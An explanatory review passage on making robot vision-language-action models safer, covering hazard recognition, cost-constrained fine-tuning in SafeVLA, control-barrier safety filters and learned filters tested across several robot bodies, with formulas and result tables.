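Broad pretraining might fill some of these gaps. Internet images and text cover fires, knives and broken glass, so a VLA could in principle recognise dangers that no robot demonstration has shown. Vo and Phung (2026) looked for signs of this in three VLAs in *Beyond Behaviour*, using 1,506 videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug, starting a fire or stabbing someone. They gave each model single frames from the videos with the instruction "complete the household task".

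They first measured how unusual the frame-to-frame changes in a model's internal activity were, compared with changes during calm parts of the videos. The changes became more unusual as the harm approached, and were most unusual when it became visible. This pattern was clearest in the parts of the model that process images and language, and weaker in the part that generates actions.

Much of this signal may be a response to movement, because a falling mug changes the picture a lot whether or not it breaks. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of motion and change in appearance, the difference in the image and language parts of the models shrank to about a third of its original size. The remaining difference is only weak evidence that the models recognise danger itself.

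They then reconstructed the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simple simulated scene, and calculated how directly the model's first action approached the danger:

$$R=\frac{\text{distance to danger before}-\text{distance after}}{\text{distance moved}}$$

If the gripper moves 5 cm and ends up 4 cm closer to the danger, $R$ is 0.8. Values above 0.5 counted as moving towards the danger, and values below −0.5 as moving away. A gripper that moved a short way in a random direction would fall into each group about a quarter of the time. On the larger video collection, all three models moved mostly towards the danger. On the smaller one, two of them did, but X-VLA moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

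Vo and Phung did not measure actions in calm frames, so they can't say whether the danger changed the movement at all, or conclude that the models detected the danger but did not act on it. In videos of a robot causing harm, the harm usually happens near whatever the robot is handling, so an arm that reached for the nearest object would also score as approaching danger. Approaching is sometimes the right response, for instance to turn off a burner.

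*Act on What You See* reports a similar mismatch in robots that move among people. The internal activity of pretrained VLAs distinguished people from objects and contained signals of future collisions, but behaviour cloning did not turn these signals into suitable actions. The paper proposes a remedy that includes training on pairs of scenes in which a person and an object trade places. These pairs are a targeted form of diversity, because the right action changes along with the image.

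Pretraining may therefore help a robot recognise hazards without making it avoid them. Behaviour cloning encourages a policy to use a danger signal only if the demonstrators acted differently when the danger was present. This would also explain why $\pi_{0.5}$, despite its pretraining, collided in about three-quarters of episodes before Cui and colleagues trained it on their tasks.

### Training with a limit on harm

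Constrained fine-tuning takes a model that can already do a task and trains it further with a limit on safety cost. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to a one-armed mobile robot that has to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Their starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation.

They drew training scenes from 150,000 simulated homes and defined five hazards:

- narrow corners where the robot gets stuck
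- obstacles that it has seen but that are no longer in view
- fragile objects close to the target
- objects that could easily fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost. During training, the policy tries to maximise its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and the software adjusts the weight $\lambda$ after each round:

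$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(C-b),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here $C$ is the measured cost, $b$ is the cost budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\alpha$ is 0.035, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the policy is 10 points over budget, $\lambda$ rises by 0.35 and violations are penalised more heavily. Once the cost is below the budget, $\lambda$ falls again and training gives more weight to the task. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that the same kind of robot incurred after training for task success alone.

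| Training after or instead of imitation | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Find and pick up: success | Find and pick up: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Reward for the task only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Cost deducted from reward | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
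| Cost budget | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Compared with training for the task alone, training with the budget cut the total safety cost across the three tasks by 84% and raised the success rate by about three percentage points. Training for the task alone had tripled the safety cost when the robot had to find and pick up objects, so the robot had become more dangerous as it learned to complete more tasks.

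The constraint worked less well without suitable scenes. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train robots in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. A robot that never comes near a stove in training gets no penalties that would teach it to act safely around one. The experiment removed both variety and hazards, so it doesn't show which mattered more, but it suggests that diversity and constrained training work best together.

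### Testing the limit under changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test scenes, separately and all at once. When the robot had to find objects, these changes raised the average cost by 1.1 and lowered success by about four points. The policy was still far safer than the one trained only for the task. However, its cost exceeded the task's budget of about 2.3 under each of the four changes, reaching 3.2 when everything changed at once. A policy that stays within its budget in training can therefore exceed it when only the appearance of a room changes.

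They also tested five safety rules not used in training, such as not bumping into walls and not getting stuck in doorways. The total cost under these rules was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for the policy trained only for the task. The original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations of the new rules, so the test mostly measured protection against familiar hazards.

The policy was also tested in new buildings, which were harder, with 81 types of scene including shops and hospitals. The robot apparently became no more dangerous in these unfamiliar surroundings. The policy's average cost was only 1.0, compared with 10.5 after training for the task alone. But its success rate fell to 39%, less than half of what it had been in the original test of finding objects.

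Some of that safety may come from inactivity. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot tasks it could hardly ever complete, the safer policy had a cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained only for the task. They note that the safer policy often explored for a while and then mostly stopped moving. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the same models with an added program that selects among their actions. It reports success and episode length alongside cost to distinguish a safer path from an episode that ended early.

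Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot. The robot avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but they do not report the number of trials.

Later projects try to improve on this method. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected cost leave some violations in place or make robots too cautious. Its method pursues reward when a learned estimate indicates that the robot is safe, and switches to recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 points higher. Constrained training also usually takes a great deal of practice, including unsafe attempts, so *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the policy practise in a learned video model that predicts future costs. This could reduce accidents during training, but the model may predict badly when a hazard is unlike anything in its data.

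### Correcting actions while the robot runs

A cost budget limits the average over many episodes, so it has the weakness that SPiDR was designed to address and does not stop any particular action. *VLSA* argues on these grounds for run-time filters, which check each action before the robot carries it out. The guard that Pham and colleagues added to navigation agents is a simple example.

Many filters for robot arms use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe. Cui and colleagues use the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle minus a required gap:

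$$h_t=d_t-d_{\text{safe}},\qquad h_{t+1}\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

The condition on the right limits how much of the remaining margin the robot may use up in one step. Suppose the arm must stay at least 3 cm from the bottle, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the arm is 13 cm away. The margin is 10 cm. After the next step it must be at least 8 cm, so the arm must be at least 11 cm from the bottle. After another step, the arm must be at least 9.4 cm away. Applying the condition at every step gives $h_t\ge(1-\gamma)^t h_0$, so a margin that starts out positive never reaches zero, and the distance the arm may move towards the bottle in one step shrinks as it gets closer.

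VLAs usually predict several actions at once, and correcting each one separately can make the arm jitter. Cui and colleagues therefore correct the whole group. Their filter works as follows:

1. The VLA proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The filter predicts where each action would take the arm.
3. It searches for a sequence that meets the barrier condition, stays as close as possible to the VLA's proposal and changes smoothly from one action to the next.
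4. The robot carries out the corrected sequence, and the VLA proposes another.

They tested this on a physical arm with a task similar to the kitchen example. A $\pi_0$ policy had to move a blue bowl onto a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. Without the filter, the arm went straight for the plate and knocked the bottle over, but with it, the arm went round the bottle and delivered the bowl. They describe a single case and don't report the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often.

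The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the formula. The filter may break the condition but incurs a penalty for doing so, because otherwise there might be no permitted action, for example when a hand moves quickly towards the arm. The guarantee also holds only if the filter's measurements and predictions are right.

A safety filter can fail when the robot misjudges where objects are, which is the main reply to the claim that filters make diverse training unnecessary. If the camera system places a bottle 5 cm farther away than it is, a filter that stops the arm at an apparent distance of 3 cm acts only after the arm has hit the bottle. Diverse training can reduce such errors, as Tobin and colleagues showed by adding clutter to their training pictures. Huang and colleagues found that varied motions also help a policy finish its task after a filter has pushed it off course.

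### A filter trained on several robot bodies

Filters can also be learned, and learned filters may themselves benefit from diverse training. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot but send another robot's elbow into an obstacle, so the filter accounts for the shape and motion of every arm segment.

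Their filter doesn't use the barrier condition. It estimates the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it does its best to avoid the obstacle from now on:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the current clearance and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. If an arm is 5 cm from a box but needs 8 cm to stop, its clearance is positive but $V$ is −3 cm, because a collision is already unavoidable. The filter therefore has to act before $V$ becomes negative, by replacing any proposed action that would make it negative with an evasive one.

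Tabbara and colleagues used five simulated robots and five tasks. They trained the filter on four of the robots and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each of the others as the unseen robot. The planner controlling the robot did not account for the obstacle, so collisions were common without the filter.

| | Collision rate | Success rate | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
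| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% | – |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| Filter, unseen robot | 49.8% | 29.4% | 9.2% |

On an unseen robot, the filter reduced collisions by 14.3 percentage points and success by 2.8 points, and changed fewer than one step in ten. But half of the episodes still had a collision. On one of the five robots, the Piper, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when the filter had not been trained on it. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee, and they have not tested it on hardware.

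Filters trained on only one robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the others, compared with 49.8% after training on four. This is weak evidence that diversity helps. Each figure averages five filters whose results varied by about eight points, so a difference of 4.6 points could be due to chance. The filters trained on four robots also started with four times as many recorded trajectories. The experiment did not vary the hazard, which was always the same drink carton.

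### Hazards that a distance doesn't capture

A safety filter that measures distance would not stop a kitchen robot arm from handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* to show that many household dangers depend on what objects are for and who is nearby. They conclude that a robot able to do many different tasks may need guardrails that are "safety generalists", with an equally broad understanding of danger. Like the policy, such a guardrail would have to handle hazards that its training did not cover.

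Varied training and added safeguards can't protect against some hazards, because the robot has no sensor for them. A robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk however varied its training was. Sinha and colleagues recommend new sensors for such cases, and soft materials, which reduce the harm when control fails even if nobody foresaw the accident.

They also want training data to include failures and rare events as well as expert successes. Such data would cover more hazards, but collecting it on real robots could put people in danger. Simulating accidents avoids that danger, at least for hazards the developers have thought to simulate.

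According to Sinha and colleagues, developers want to keep the broad abilities that a model gained in pretraining, but they also have to specialise it until it is safe enough for a particular use. They consider it an open question how far developers can specialise a model without losing those abilities.

In the SafeVLA experiments, Zhang and colleagues' robot became safer and slightly more successful, but mostly at the kinds of task they had fine-tuned it on. In *RoboPRO*, training only on cluttered scenes gave the best results in clutter, but success in clean scenes was 11 points lower than with a mixed set of the same size. Training on the mixed set lowered safe success in clutter by only about two points, so keeping ordinary scenes in the training data seems to preserve general ability with little loss in clutter. A stronger test than either would be to fine-tune a VLA for safety on some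 household tasks, then measure both success and collisions on the tasks left out.
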